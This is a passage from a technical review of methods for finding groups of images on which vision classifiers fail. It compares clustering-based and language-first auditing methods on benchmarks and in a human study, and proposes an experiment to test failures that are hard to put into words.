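GEORGE can't find a failure that spans several classes, because it clusters each class separately. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, avoid this by searching the whole last layer for one region with a high loss. The region has a centre μ and a precision τ, and each image receives a weight that falls to zero with distance from the centre:

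*k*ᵢ = max(1 − τ‖*x*ᵢ − μ‖², 0)

Spotlight moves and resizes the region to maximise the weighted average loss inside it. The weights must add up to at least *S*, because otherwise the region would shrink to a single badly misclassified image. To find a second region, the method reduces the loss of the images covered by the first and searches again.

The minimum size *S* raises a similar problem to γ. If *S* were 10% of the 1,000 bus images, a region around the glare would have to include about 50 other images, and its error rate would fall from 80% to about 46%. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% and found that the smallest regions were too selective to show a common theme and the largest were too inclusive. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data.

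They also applied the method to a set of Amazon reviews, where the first region it found held reviews in Spanish. A model trained on English sentences consistently classified these as negative. The individual reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabelled, so inspecting the worst errors one by one would mostly have revealed faults in the data rather than this fault in the model.

d'Eon and colleagues warn that a biased representation can hide an important failure. They give Waterbirds as an example. If a classifier has learned to recognise only backgrounds, its activations will mostly describe backgrounds, and Spotlight won't be able to separate the types of bird. They had not tested this. GEORGE did find clusters that contained over 90% of the waterbirds on land and of the landbirds on water, but the target birds made up only 19% and 33% of those clusters. This supports part of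 the warning, because the activations kept some information about the birds but not enough to isolate them.

### Exaggerating a spurious feature before clustering

A large network can also be hard to audit this way. It may learn both the spurious feature and the real one, and fit nearly all of its training images, so the images that go against the correlation don't stand out. *FACTS*, by Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, deals with this by training a second, deliberately biased classifier on the same data.

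The method biases the classifier with heavy weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that forces the network to learn a simple rule. When the background is easier to learn than the object, that rule relies on the background. Training is repeated with several penalty strengths, and the one kept is the one that makes the classifier's probability for the correct label vary most among images of the same class. Images that follow the correlation between background and label get a high probability, and the exceptions get a low one.

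In a test where 95% of the images with a given background belonged to one class, a standard classifier's training accuracy differed by 0.1 points between images that followed this correlation and images that didn't. The biased classifier's accuracy differed by 23 points.

FACTS then fits a mixture model to each class. As in Domino, one term covers the CLIP embedding and the other covers predictions, here the biased classifier's full set of class scores instead of only the winning label. The scores contribute most of the performance. Yenamandra and colleagues measured *precision-at-10*, the share of the ten top-ranked images in a group that belong to the true failure slice. It was 0.38 with CLIP alone, 0.58 with the class scores alone and 0.62 with both. So FACTS includes a text-aligned embedding but depends on it much less than Domino does.

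In a class of birds that the training data linked with grass, the two groups with the lowest accuracy (21% and 22%) were birds in water and birds at sunset. The researchers formed the groups first, then named them with the method of Kim and colleagues.

FACTS looks for a narrower range of failures than Domino does, those that come from a spurious correlation in the training data. It assumes that each image has at most one spurious feature. If lens glare is equally common in images of buses and trucks and makes both hard to recognise, exaggerating the correlations won't reveal the problem. FACTS also requires the training data, because the engineer has to train another classifier.

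### Grouping errors by the training examples behind them

Two errors can look different and still have the same cause. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) propose grouping errors by cause, using influence functions. These functions estimate how much the loss on a test image would change if the model were retrained without a particular training image. Each test image then has a list of scores, one for every training image. If two errors have similar lists, the same training images pushed the model towards both.

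These lists are as long as the training set, so the method replaces them with *influence embeddings*. For each image, it takes the gradient of the loss, which describes how to change the model's parameters to reduce that loss, and compresses it to 100 numbers. The influence of a training image on a test image can still be calculated by multiplying their embeddings number by number and adding up the results. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then forms the groups.

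A simplified version shows what makes two images similar. If only the last layer counts, the similarity between two images is

[(*y* − *p*) · (*y*′ − *p*′)] × (*x* · *x*′)

Here *x* is the image's last-layer activation, *y* is its true label written as zeros and a one, and *p* is the classifier's probabilities. The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add operation. The first part measures whether the classifier makes the same kind of error on both images, and the second measures whether their activations are similar. If the classifier gives each of two buses a probability of 0.1 for "bus" and 0.9 for "truck", *y* − *p* is (0.9, −0.9) for both, and the first part is 1.62. If the second image is instead a bus with a probability of 0.95 for "bus", the first part drops to 0.09. If it is a truck with a probability of 0.9 for "bus" and 0.1 for "truck", the first part is −1.62, so the two kinds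 of mistake tend to end up in different groups.

This formula has no γ because the derivation fixes the balance between appearance and error. The engineer therefore doesn't have to choose the balance, which is hard to do well, but also can't adjust it when the groups turn out incoherent.

Wang and colleagues searched ImageNet for groups of at least 25 test images on which the model's accuracy was at most 40%. One such group consisted mainly of vine snakes and analogue clocks. They then looked for the training images that had most harmed the model's performance on this group, and all of those they examined contained a clock hand, which looks like a thin snake. An audit that works through captions one class at a time would probably not link snakes with clocks, because their captions share no obvious word.

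In another experiment, the researchers put a tag, a stripe or a blur on every training X-ray from one age class and left the test images unchanged. The classifiers failed on test images of that class, and the method found the failing group each time. About 80% of the training images most harmful to that group carried the artificial mark. The failing images had in common that they lacked the mark the model had learned to rely on.

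Failures of this kind also occur in practice. Sohoni and colleagues cite a well-known chest X-ray model that performed much worse on collapsed lungs without a chest drain, a common treatment. Keyword extraction is poorly suited to these cases because a captioner rarely mentions what is missing from an image.

Wang and colleagues point out that the validation set must contain the kind of error in question, and that a person still has to work out which feature of the harmful training images caused it. The method also needs the training data and the model's parameters, so it can't be used on a model available only through an API. It uses only the audited model's gradients, so it brings in no outside language, but it can't distinguish images that the model treats identically.

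### Separating features instead of forming groups

Every method so far puts each image in one group, or at least favours one. A photograph of a red bus at night with lens glare may end up with either the red buses or the night scenes, though it fits both. *HiBug2*'s criticism that embeddings tangle attributes together is partly about this. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few of them, so one image can have both a "night" feature and a "glare" feature.

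Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on DINOv3's activations for small patches of ImageNet photographs, without using labels. They then checked whether any single feature responded to each kind of object in ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have labeled objects such as people and toilets. Their score, mean average precision, would be 1 if every kind of object had a feature that responded more strongly to all of that object's patches than to any other patch.

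| Method | Network that supplied the activations | Mean average precision on ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, 16,384 clusters | DINOv3 | 0.031 |
| Principal component analysis | DINOv3 | 0.093 |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | DINOv3 | 0.224 |
| Best sparse autoencoder | DINOv3 | 0.389 |
| Same design as the best | Perception Encoder | 0.110 |

Domino also uses principal component analysis, the standard compression method. The Perception Encoder, like CLIP, learned by matching images with text. Beattie and colleagues take its low score as a sign that training on images alone gives activations that are easier to split into separate features. This fits the worry about text-aligned embeddings, but the study compares only two networks, which differ in more than whether their training used text.

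The study looked for known objects, not failures. To use the features in an audit, an engineer would need a rule for deciding which of the 16,384 matter. Beattie and colleagues offer such a rule for telling apart butterfly species that look almost the same. They rank each feature by how well it separates two species, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). For three pairs of mimics, a specialist judged that between 60% and 100% of the five top-ranked features matched traits that biologists already use.

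An engineer could apply the same rule to errors and correct images. For a feature that is either on or off, the score is its share among the errors minus its share among the correct images. A perfect glare detector in the bus example would score 0.27 − 0.01, or about 0.25. Like the keyword score in Bias-to-Text, the rule favours common failures over rare but severe ones. Sorting features by the error rate among the images that contain them would avoid this, but would also bring up features that occur in only a handful of images.

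Rare features are also harder to learn. When Beattie and colleagues repeated the test on fish, the best-matching features were less accurate for body parts that took up few patches in the data. They suggest that searches for rare structures may need more data, targeted sampling or new algorithms.

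## Does clustering first find failures that language-first auditing misses?

Researchers usually test an audit by running it on a classifier with a known weakness and checking whether one of the groups it returns matches that weakness. In such tests, clustering beats some language-first methods and loses to others. But every weakness in these tests has a name, so the results provide little evidence about failures that are hard to describe in words.

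### Domino's 1,235 test cases

In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from face photographs, ImageNet, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a dataset, a classifier and at least one slice on which the classifier did worse. The researchers defined the slices with class labels or metadata and created them in three ways:

- For a rare slice, they made a subclass scarce in the training data, at 1–10% of its class.
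- For a correlation slice, they tied the label to some other property, such as birds to skies. The classifier tends to fail where the two come apart.
- For a noisy-label slice, they gave 1–30% of a subclass the wrong label.

They trained some classifiers on these datasets and kept those that were at least 10 points less accurate on the slice than elsewhere. For the other cases, they simulated a classifier's predictions, with extra errors inside the slice and the remaining errors scattered at random. A trained classifier may also fail on a coherent group that nobody planted, and an audit that finds this group instead of the planted slice gets no credit. The simulation avoids this scoring problem.

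Domino identified 36% of the slices, and earlier methods found at most 23%. Domino missed the rest, although they all had names. On photographs, Domino's top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice, and the right phrase was in its top ten in 49–57%.

The researchers then kept Domino's grouping method and changed the embedding. With simulated classifiers on photographs, the average precision-at-10 was 0.57 with CLIP, about 0.48 with BiT (trained on images and category labels), and about 0.34 with a network with random weights. With trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both scored nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own activations, although that gap was much smaller on correlation slices.

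CLIP's lead on the simulated classifiers may come partly from the design of the test. A simulated classifier's errors depend only on whether an image belongs to the named category, and CLIP's training with text favours such categories. A trained classifier's errors also depend on how the images look, which may be why BiT catches up with CLIP there.

Finally, they kept the text-aligned embedding and changed the grouping method. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model reached 0.64, about twice the score of the next-best method, GEORGE. On correlation slices, it did worse than a much simpler method that only groups images by true label and prediction. For example, one group contains every birdless image that the classifier labels "bird".

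An invented example suggests why this can be enough. Suppose 300 of 1,000 images without birds show sky, and the classifier wrongly reports a bird in 30% of those and in 2% of the others. That gives 90 errors with sky and 14 without, so 87% of the errors are in the sky slice. In the earlier bus example, only 27% of the buses labeled as trucks had glare, so sorting by error type would leave the glare images mixed with the rest. Waterbirds and the blond-hair task in CelebA are correlation problems, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a method can separate one kind of failure from another.

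### Clustering and tags on the same four datasets

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compares four clustering methods with HiBug2, a language-first method that tags images and searches for combinations of tags with low accuracy. The comparison uses Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets with known failures, MetaShift and MNIST-Sum. MetaShift contains cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. MNIST-Sum contains pairs of handwritten digits that the classifier has to add up. The researchers coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red and made pairs of 2s scarce.

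Each cell in the table gives precision-at-10, followed by the share of the whole group that belongs to the true slice.

| Method | How it forms groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | CLIP embedding, labels and predictions | 0.53 / 0.05 | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.44 / 0.14 |
| GEORGE | The classifier's activations, class by class | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.33 / 0.23 |
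| Spotlight | Regions with high loss | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| k-means | Similarity of embeddings only | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| HiBug2 | Combinations of tags | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.55 |
| CB-SLICE, on a different kind of classifier | Errors with similar concept scores | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.91 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

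Domino had higher precision-at-10 than HiBug2 on Waterbirds and MetaShift, but their scores on CelebA and MNIST-Sum didn't differ significantly. The clustering methods differed from one another more than Domino differed from the tag-based HiBug2. Konforti and colleagues suggest that k-means does poorly because it ignores errors, and Spotlight because a high loss doesn't distinguish one kind of failure from another.

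HiBug2 was ahead on three of the four datasets when purity was measured over the whole group. On Waterbirds, about half of Domino's top ten images belonged to the true slice, but only 5% of the whole group did. If a classifier is right on 63% of the slice and 97% of everything else, its accuracy on such a group is about 95%. An engineer who measured accuracy on the whole group would hardly notice a problem, but might notice one by looking at the ten top-ranked images. The researchers used a general measure of cluster separation to set the number of groups between 2 and 20, which may have made Domino's groups larger than they would be with its usual 25.

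CB-SLICE, the paper's own method, has the best scores but works only on a *concept bottleneck model*, a classifier that first predicts human-readable properties, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then derives the label from them. CB-SLICE finds the properties that most affect the label on misclassified images and groups those images by their scores for these properties. It names each group after the properties that most determine membership. On the same type of classifier, Domino's precision-at-10 was 0.62, 0.64, 0.86 and 0.41 on the four datasets.

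CB-SLICE forms groups before it names them, but each score it uses already has a name. In all four datasets, the list of properties included those that define the true slices. For MNIST-Sum, the researchers added "red" to the list themselves. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that CB-SLICE depends on complete annotations. The method's success therefore shows how well an audit can do when it has the right words, but it isn't evidence that clustering can make up for missing words.

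CB-SLICE also returned groups that matched no known slice. In one, the classifier classified a "3" on the right as a "2". In another, it misclassified landbirds that it wrongly predicted to be medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, and medium-sized birds in front of a lake were never landbirds. The classifier was right on about 80% of all landbirds on water, so the background alone didn't explain its errors. The benchmark's true slice, "landbirds on water", describes this failure only coarsely. Konforti and colleagues could judge such groups only by looking at examples, because they had no true answer to compare them with.

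### Testing whether errors rise with a verbal hypothesis

GH-ESD, whose hypotheses matched 90% of the known slices in the test described earlier, searches for failures in object detectors. These are models that draw boxes around the objects in a photograph. It works in three steps:

1. A language model lists reasons why a detector might fail at the task, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model also describes parts of sampled images, and the language model turns attributes that recur in the descriptions into further hypotheses.
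2. For each hypothesis, a vision-language model looks at each object, whether the detector got it right or wrong, and answers yes or no. The object's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
3. The method keeps objects that score above 0.5 and sorts them by score. It moves a window along the sorted list and, in each position, fits a straight line to the errors against the scores. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

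If detectors fail on bicycles partly hidden by a person, they should make more errors as the match with that description improves. GH-ESD rejected "very distant cars" because the trend was inconsistent. Taking the steepest of many lines could let chance patterns through, but a rank-correlation test gave almost the same overall accuracy and held up after a correction for testing many hypotheses. This step helps prevent false alarms but not silent misses, because it tests only the hypotheses that the first step produced.

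*GH-ESD* tests its method on GESD, a dataset built for this purpose. The dataset collects the errors from running four object detectors and one segmentation model (which outlines objects pixel by pixel) on more than 12,000 photographs. Three computer-vision researchers studied the errors and wrote 42 hypotheses, half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching individual errors to the hypotheses.

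| Method on GESD's detection errors | Approach | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | Sentences written by models | 0.73 |
| HiBug2 | Combinations of tags | 0.63 |
| HiBug, adapted | Tags from a prepared list | 0.31 |
| FACTS, adapted | Clustering | 0.28 |

The best baseline was HiBug2, which is also language-first, so GH-ESD's lead of 0.10 measures the advantage of sentences over tags. HiBug2 scored 0.63 with either a GPT or a Gemini model, so the choice of language model doesn't explain the gap. It produced 3,666 groups to GH-ESD's 102 but recovered only 71% of the known slices.

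The score for clustering is harder to interpret because FACTS was designed to classify whole images. The researchers adapted it by counting an image as wrong if the detector made any mistake in it. A photograph with nine correct boxes and one wrong box counts as an error, and the clustering uses the whole scene instead of the object that caused the error. In a separate check on the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects", GH-ESD's precision-at-10 fell from 0.80 to 0.60 when it worked with whole images. HiBug2 also aggregated errors by image and still did much better than FACTS, so working with whole images probably explains only part of the gap.

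Most of GH-ESD's success came from what the language model knew before it saw the data. Hypotheses based on general knowledge alone scored 0.62, those based on the images scored 0.21, and the two together scored 0.73. This is a concern for silent misses, because a model can list them in advance only if people have already written about similar failures. The benchmark also suits this approach, since experts wrote its true slices in the same kind of sentences.

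### Language-based methods on benchmarks for classifiers

The same team compared methods on three image-classification benchmarks, where clustering did much better. NICO++ contains photographs of six categories, such as birds and plants, in six contexts, such as grass and dim lighting. The percentages in the table show how strongly the researchers tied categories to contexts. Most figures for the competing methods come from those methods' own papers, so classifiers and test images may differ.

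| Method | Approach | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++, 75% | NICO++, 90% | NICO++, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Clustering | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | Clustering | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ViG-FACTS, a variant of FACTS | Clustering | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Bias-to-Text | Keywords from captions | 0.92 | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| LADDER | Hypotheses from sentences | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
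| GH-ESD | Hypotheses from models | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Domino's perfect score on Waterbirds contrasts with the 0.53 that Konforti and colleagues measured. One likely reason is that they took their validation images from the training set, where the link between bird and background holds and exceptions are rare. The official validation set doesn't have this link, so a clustering method has many more exceptions to work with. A real audit usually resembles the harder setup with few exceptions, because data from the same source tends to share the training data's correlations.

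GH-ESD has the highest score on NICO++ in two of the three settings, but its language model had strong hints about where to look. The spurious features in these benchmarks are the contexts in NICO++ and the backgrounds in Waterbirds. GH-ESD's task description for NICO++ listed all six contexts, and the one for Waterbirds explained that the dataset's makers had pasted birds onto different backgrounds. The clustering methods don't take a task description. An engineer who audits a real model usually has no list of its spurious features.

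*LADDER* reports the opposite ranking to the table, with its method beating Domino and FACTS on six datasets and leading by 50% on medical images. The method subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones and retrieves the sentences closest to the difference. A language model uses these sentences to hypothesise which features the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack. LADDER then measures accuracy on the images without the proposed feature. On chest X-rays, the classifier recognised about 98% of collapsed lungs with a chest tube but only 31% without one.

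This approach can therefore reveal that something is missing from an image, which keyword extraction seldom does. LADDER finds the tube in texts that match the correctly classified X-rays, where radiologists do mention it. It also used records attached to mammograms to find a 19.5-point difference in accuracy between patients over 70 and everyone else. Clustering images would reveal such a gap only if the embedding captured age.

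But LADDER still depends on text. In one test, its researchers trained a classifier on synthetic images in which one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red box. LADDER identified the pattern, but the captions already described the positions of the boxes, so the test doesn't show that the method would notice a pattern that a captioner had left out. On chest X-rays, LADDER did better with radiologists' reports than with descriptions generated by models.

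*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no images of its own. A language model writes a description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier returns its probability for a chosen class. The language model then revises the description to raise that probability. To audit the classifier, a vision-language model describes the high-probability images, and the most frequent terms become the suspected biases. On Waterbirds, this produced "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

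Carnemolla and colleagues evaluated these terms by using them to retrain the classifier. They used CLIP to compare each training image with the terms and find the images that went against the suspected bias. The retraining gave weight to whichever group had the highest loss.

| How the retraining identified the groups | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
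| No groups (ordinary training) | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| GEORGE's clusters | 76.2% | 54.9% |
| UNBOX's terms | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Keywords from Bias-to-Text | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| LADDER's hypotheses | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| True group labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |

Language-based methods do far better than GEORGE here, but accuracy after retraining is an indirect measure of an audit. Once a method produces the word "water", CLIP can sort the whole training set by it, so the result depends as much on CLIP and the retraining recipe as on the audit. LADDER's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varies with the recipe. It is 92.4% in this table, 91.4% in its own paper and 89.6% when GH-ESD's researchers reran it. Domino reached 89.8% in the GH-ESD comparison.

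### Why the benchmarks favour failures with names

The true slices in all these tests come from something that people had already put into words.

| Test | Where the true slices come from | What happens to other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Domino's test cases | Class labels and metadata | Earn no credit with trained classifiers and are absent, by design, with simulated ones |
| CB-SLICE's datasets | Known properties, all on the list of concepts | Konforti and colleagues judge them by example |
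| GESD | Hypotheses written by three experts | The dataset's makers replaced these predictions with the correct answer |
| Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++ | Labels for background, gender or context | Earn no credit |

Eyuboglu and colleagues defined slices by labels and metadata because a meaningful annotation guarantees a coherent slice. GESD overwrites the remaining predictions so that unknown errors don't interfere with scoring. Both decisions make the score easier to interpret, but they remove the cases that matter most for comparing clustering with language. If the detectors in GESD had a consistent failure that the three experts couldn't describe, the dataset would show no errors there, and no audit could find it.

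The recall measured on such a benchmark therefore applies only to failures that can be described in words. Nobody knows what share of a model's real failures can't be. If it were a fifth, and GH-ESD found none of those, GH-ESD's recall over all failures would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, while its benchmark score stayed at 90%.

An engineer can act on a group of images without a description, for instance by collecting more images like them or by retraining on the group, as GEORGE does. This weakens a possible defense of the benchmarks, that a failure without a name is of little use to an engineer. Eyuboglu and colleagues build that view into their definition of a slice, which must match a concept that people understand.

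Even if every failure can be described, clustering can help find the ones nobody thought to name, because it doesn't need a hypothesis first. For example, Spotlight found Spanish reviews among English ones, a failure that is easy to describe once a person sees the reviews together. Cases like this are the best evidence so far that clustering adds something, but they are only individual cases. d'Eon and colleagues didn't run a language-first audit on the same reviews, and a language model that read them might well have noticed the Spanish.

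We can't tell from average scores whether clustering finds failures that language-first auditing misses, even when those failures have names. If clustering and tags each find half of the true slices, they could find the same half, so that using both adds nothing, or opposite halves, so that together they find every slice. Konforti and colleagues average over only two true slices per dataset, so Domino's 0.53 on Waterbirds could come from two slices at about 0.5 each or from one near 1 and the other near 0. To measure what clustering adds, researchers would have to report which slices each method found.

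The closest evidence comes from one of UNBOX's failures. Carnemolla and colleagues found that it struggled with ImageNet's "howler monkey" class, where many photographs contain dense foliage with subtle combinations of texture and shape. Because these are hard to put into words, revising the description barely changed the classifier's probability, and the search went back and forth without settling. However, the example concerns what a classifier associates with a class, not a slice on which it fails, and Carnemolla and colleagues didn't test whether clustering would have isolated the foliage.

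### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these benchmarks plants a feature that is visible but hard to describe. The features that researchers planted in the experiments described so far, such as greyness, stripes, blur and coloured boxes, all have common names. Eyuboglu and colleagues' procedure for generating test cases could be adapted as follows:

1. Choose candidate features, such as a faint texture made by adding a fixed mixture of wave patterns to a photograph. Keep only those that people can reliably recognise in new images after seeing a few examples.
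2. Check that each feature resists description. One group of people and several captioners describe images that contain it, and a second group uses the descriptions to sort new images. The feature qualifies if the second group does no better than chance.
3. Train classifiers that fail on the feature. For example, put the texture on many trucks and almost no buses, so that the classifier tends to mistake a bus with the texture for a truck. Leave enough other errors in the class that only about a quarter of them contain the texture. Otherwise, sorting by error type would be enough.
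4. Build a matching set of classifiers with features that are easy to name, such as a red stripe, and with the same slice sizes and performance gaps.
5. Run language-first and clustering methods on both sets. Let each method return the same number of groups, with ten images for each, and score the images without looking at the names.

The comparison between the two sets matters more than the score on either. If language-first methods find the stripes but not the textures, while clustering finds both about equally often, then clustering finds failures that language-first methods miss. If both approaches miss the textures, the embeddings probably don't represent them either, and clustering won't help. The experimenters should repeat the clustering with several embeddings. If it fails with CLIP but works with DINOv3, which learned without text, the likely cause is CLIP's training on captions.

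The experiment doesn't have to be large. If clustering found 60% of the textures and language-first auditing found 30%, about 42 planted failures per method would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both methods on the same classifiers would usually reduce that number. The main weakness is that an embedding may separate an artificial texture more or less easily than the features that cause failures in practice. Natural features, such as the foliage in the howler monkey photographs, would make the test more realistic, but people would first have to mark by hand which images contain them.

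## What do people see in a group of errors without a label?

The benchmarks in the previous section scored a clustering method by whether its groups matched slices that researchers already knew about. An engineer who audits a real model has no list of known slices, so someone has to look at each group and work out what the model is getting wrong.

### Fifteen participants and sixty groups of photographs

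Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They trained a network to report which objects appear in photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, without planting any errors. They chose five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and used only photographs that contained the object in question, so every error was an object the network had missed.

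For each kind of object they made 12 groups of 20 photographs, four from each of these sources:

- Domino, which clusters CLIP embeddings together with labels and predictions.
- PlaneSpot, which clusters the network's own last-layer activations together with its confidence. It ranks groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.
- Random errors, which imitate an engineer scrolling through an unsorted list of mistakes.

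The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, four from each source, without knowing which source a group came from. Before starting on a new kind of object, they saw 40 random photographs of it and the network's overall accuracy. They then saw each group with the errors outlined in red and described the kind of photograph on which the network did badly. They also marked the photographs that fitted their description and rated how hard it was to write. Three people saw each group, and the study collected 180 descriptions in total.

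Johnson and colleagues then tested whether the network did worse on photographs that fitted each description. They used CLIP to rank all photographs of the object by similarity to the description, went through the top 80 by hand, and kept up to 40 that fitted. They compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the photographs that fitted it. They dropped 44 descriptions for which they couldn't find 15 fitting photographs, which left 136.

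Of these descriptions, 70 (51%) were correct. The share was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino's groups helped, but more than a quarter of the descriptions people wrote for them were wrong.

The results may look stronger than they are for two reasons. The significance test treats every description as independent, although three people described each group and each source supplied only 20 groups. The photographs used to check a description also seem to have come from the same pool as the groups, so some of the original errors may have reappeared and made the description look more accurate than it was.

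The percentages also depend on how the researchers searched for photographs. CLIP tends to favour clear, typical views. The network found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the test in two other ways.

| Photographs that stand for the description | Compared with | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
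|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the description | The 100 closest to the object's name | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Closest to the description | All photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Closer to the description than to the object's name | All photographs of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% |

Domino came first and random errors last every time, so the ranking is fairly trustworthy. The absolute figures are not, because people were right about Domino's groups in about half of the cases or in nearly nine out of ten, depending on the test.

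### Why a description can fit the group and still be wrong

Participants found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors. Their descriptions of these groups fitted about 13 out of 20 photographs, compared with 9 for random errors. In this study, this kind of coherence was almost unrelated to whether a description was correct (the rank correlation was between 0.06 and 0.08), although some researchers had treated it as a sign that a method works. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two methods.

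For example, suppose a network finds 70% of the stop signs in a collection of photographs. Snow appears in 100 of the photographs, and the network finds 70% of the signs in those too, so snow makes no difference. A clustering method that favours errors returns a group of 20 snowy photographs, and the network missed the sign in 14 of them.

| Snowy photographs | Number | Missed signs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
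| In the group | 20 | 14 | 30% |
| Not in the group | 80 | 16 | 80% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70% |

A participant sees 20 snowy scenes on which the network's accuracy is 30%, against 70% for stop signs in general, and concludes that the network fails in snow. Every photograph in the group does show snow, but across all snowy scenes with stop signs, the network is as accurate as it is on stop signs in general.

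This is a *selection effect*. The method picked the photographs partly because they were errors, so their error rate is weak evidence about other snowy photographs. An ordinary significance test doesn't account for this, because it assumes the photographs were drawn at random. Twenty stop signs drawn at random would include 14 or more misses only about once in 4,000 tries, so the test would make the group look like stronger evidence than it is.

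Johnson and colleagues think the effect arises because these methods are designed to return groups with many errors. They ran Domino with γ set to 10, which gives the network's predictions a lot of weight.

The same 20 photographs could also contain a real failure. Suppose a branch partly covers the sign in all of them and the network usually misses covered signs. The participant notices the snow, which fills the picture, and writes "snow". The engineer tests snow, finds no performance gap and discards the group, so the participant's description has raised a false alarm and the real failure goes undetected.

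An engineer can tell these two cases apart without describing the group in words. The engineer runs the clustering method on only part of the data. From the rest, the engineer picks the 20 photographs whose embeddings are closest to the group's centre, without looking at the network's predictions, and then counts the errors. If the group is only a product of selection, about 6 of the 20 should be errors. If covered signs are the problem and the embedding places them together, about 14 should be. Treating 10 or more errors as a real failure would give the wrong answer about 5% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second. The check fails if the embedding doesn't capture covered signs, because the nearest photographs would then be ordinary snowy scenes.

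### How asking for a description brings language back

Human inspection is supposed to catch patterns that no model puts into words. Johnson and colleagues, however, asked participants to describe a single concept clearly enough that another person could quickly sort new photographs by it. Participants who recognised what the photographs shared but couldn't express it had to write something else. In a pilot study without the single-concept rule, participants often joined two groups with "or", such as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes next to a striped animal.

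The test also depended on language, because CLIP had to match each description with photographs. The third method in the first table above found enough photographs for 160 of the 180 descriptions, so at least 24 of the 44 that the researchers dropped did have fitting photographs, which CLIP had ranked too low. Bias-to-Text can fail in the same way when it has the right phrase but doesn't connect it with the images.

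Fewer descriptions were also dropped for random errors (9 of 60) than for PlaneSpot or Domino (at least 16 each), perhaps because people described the clustered groups more specifically. Even if every description dropped from Domino was wrong and every one dropped from random errors was right, Domino would still lead, but only narrowly, with a little over 50% right against 45%.

People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 45% of the groups there were two different descriptions, and for 30% all three differed. The standard for equivalence was generous, since only one of two annotators had to consider a pair of descriptions equivalent. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 pairs that at least one of them had accepted. In one group with full agreement, all three participants wrote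 that the network missed broccoli on pizza.

Disagreement can mean that a group has no common theme, that people noticed different parts of the same theme, or that they saw the same thing but struggled to put it into words. The study can't separate these explanations, but it suggests that an engineer should collect several descriptions of each group and test them all. Johnson and colleagues also see this as a possible use of the disagreement. At these rates, three people would produce about two distinct descriptions per group.

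A study of human inspection could leave out the description. Participants would look at the 20 photographs, then sort new ones by whether they belong with the group, without seeing the network's answers. If people sorted the new photographs similarly, and the network did worse on the ones they put with the group, they would have found a failure slice, even if no one could name it. Johnson and colleagues asked each participant to mark which photographs in the group fitted their own description, but not to sort new ones.

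### Using a group without naming it

Johnson and colleagues asked for descriptions because some responses to a failure, though not all, require one. For example, a company that learns that its cars miss stop signs in snow can delay its launch in snowy regions, but it can't do much with 20 photographs alone.

GEORGE's retraining uses the clusters instead of group labels. In the comparison by Carnemolla and colleagues, it improved worst-group accuracy about half as much as true group labels did on Waterbirds, but only about a sixth as much on CelebA. A likely reason is that most of the people in the blond men's cluster weren't blond men, so the retraining focused largely on other people.

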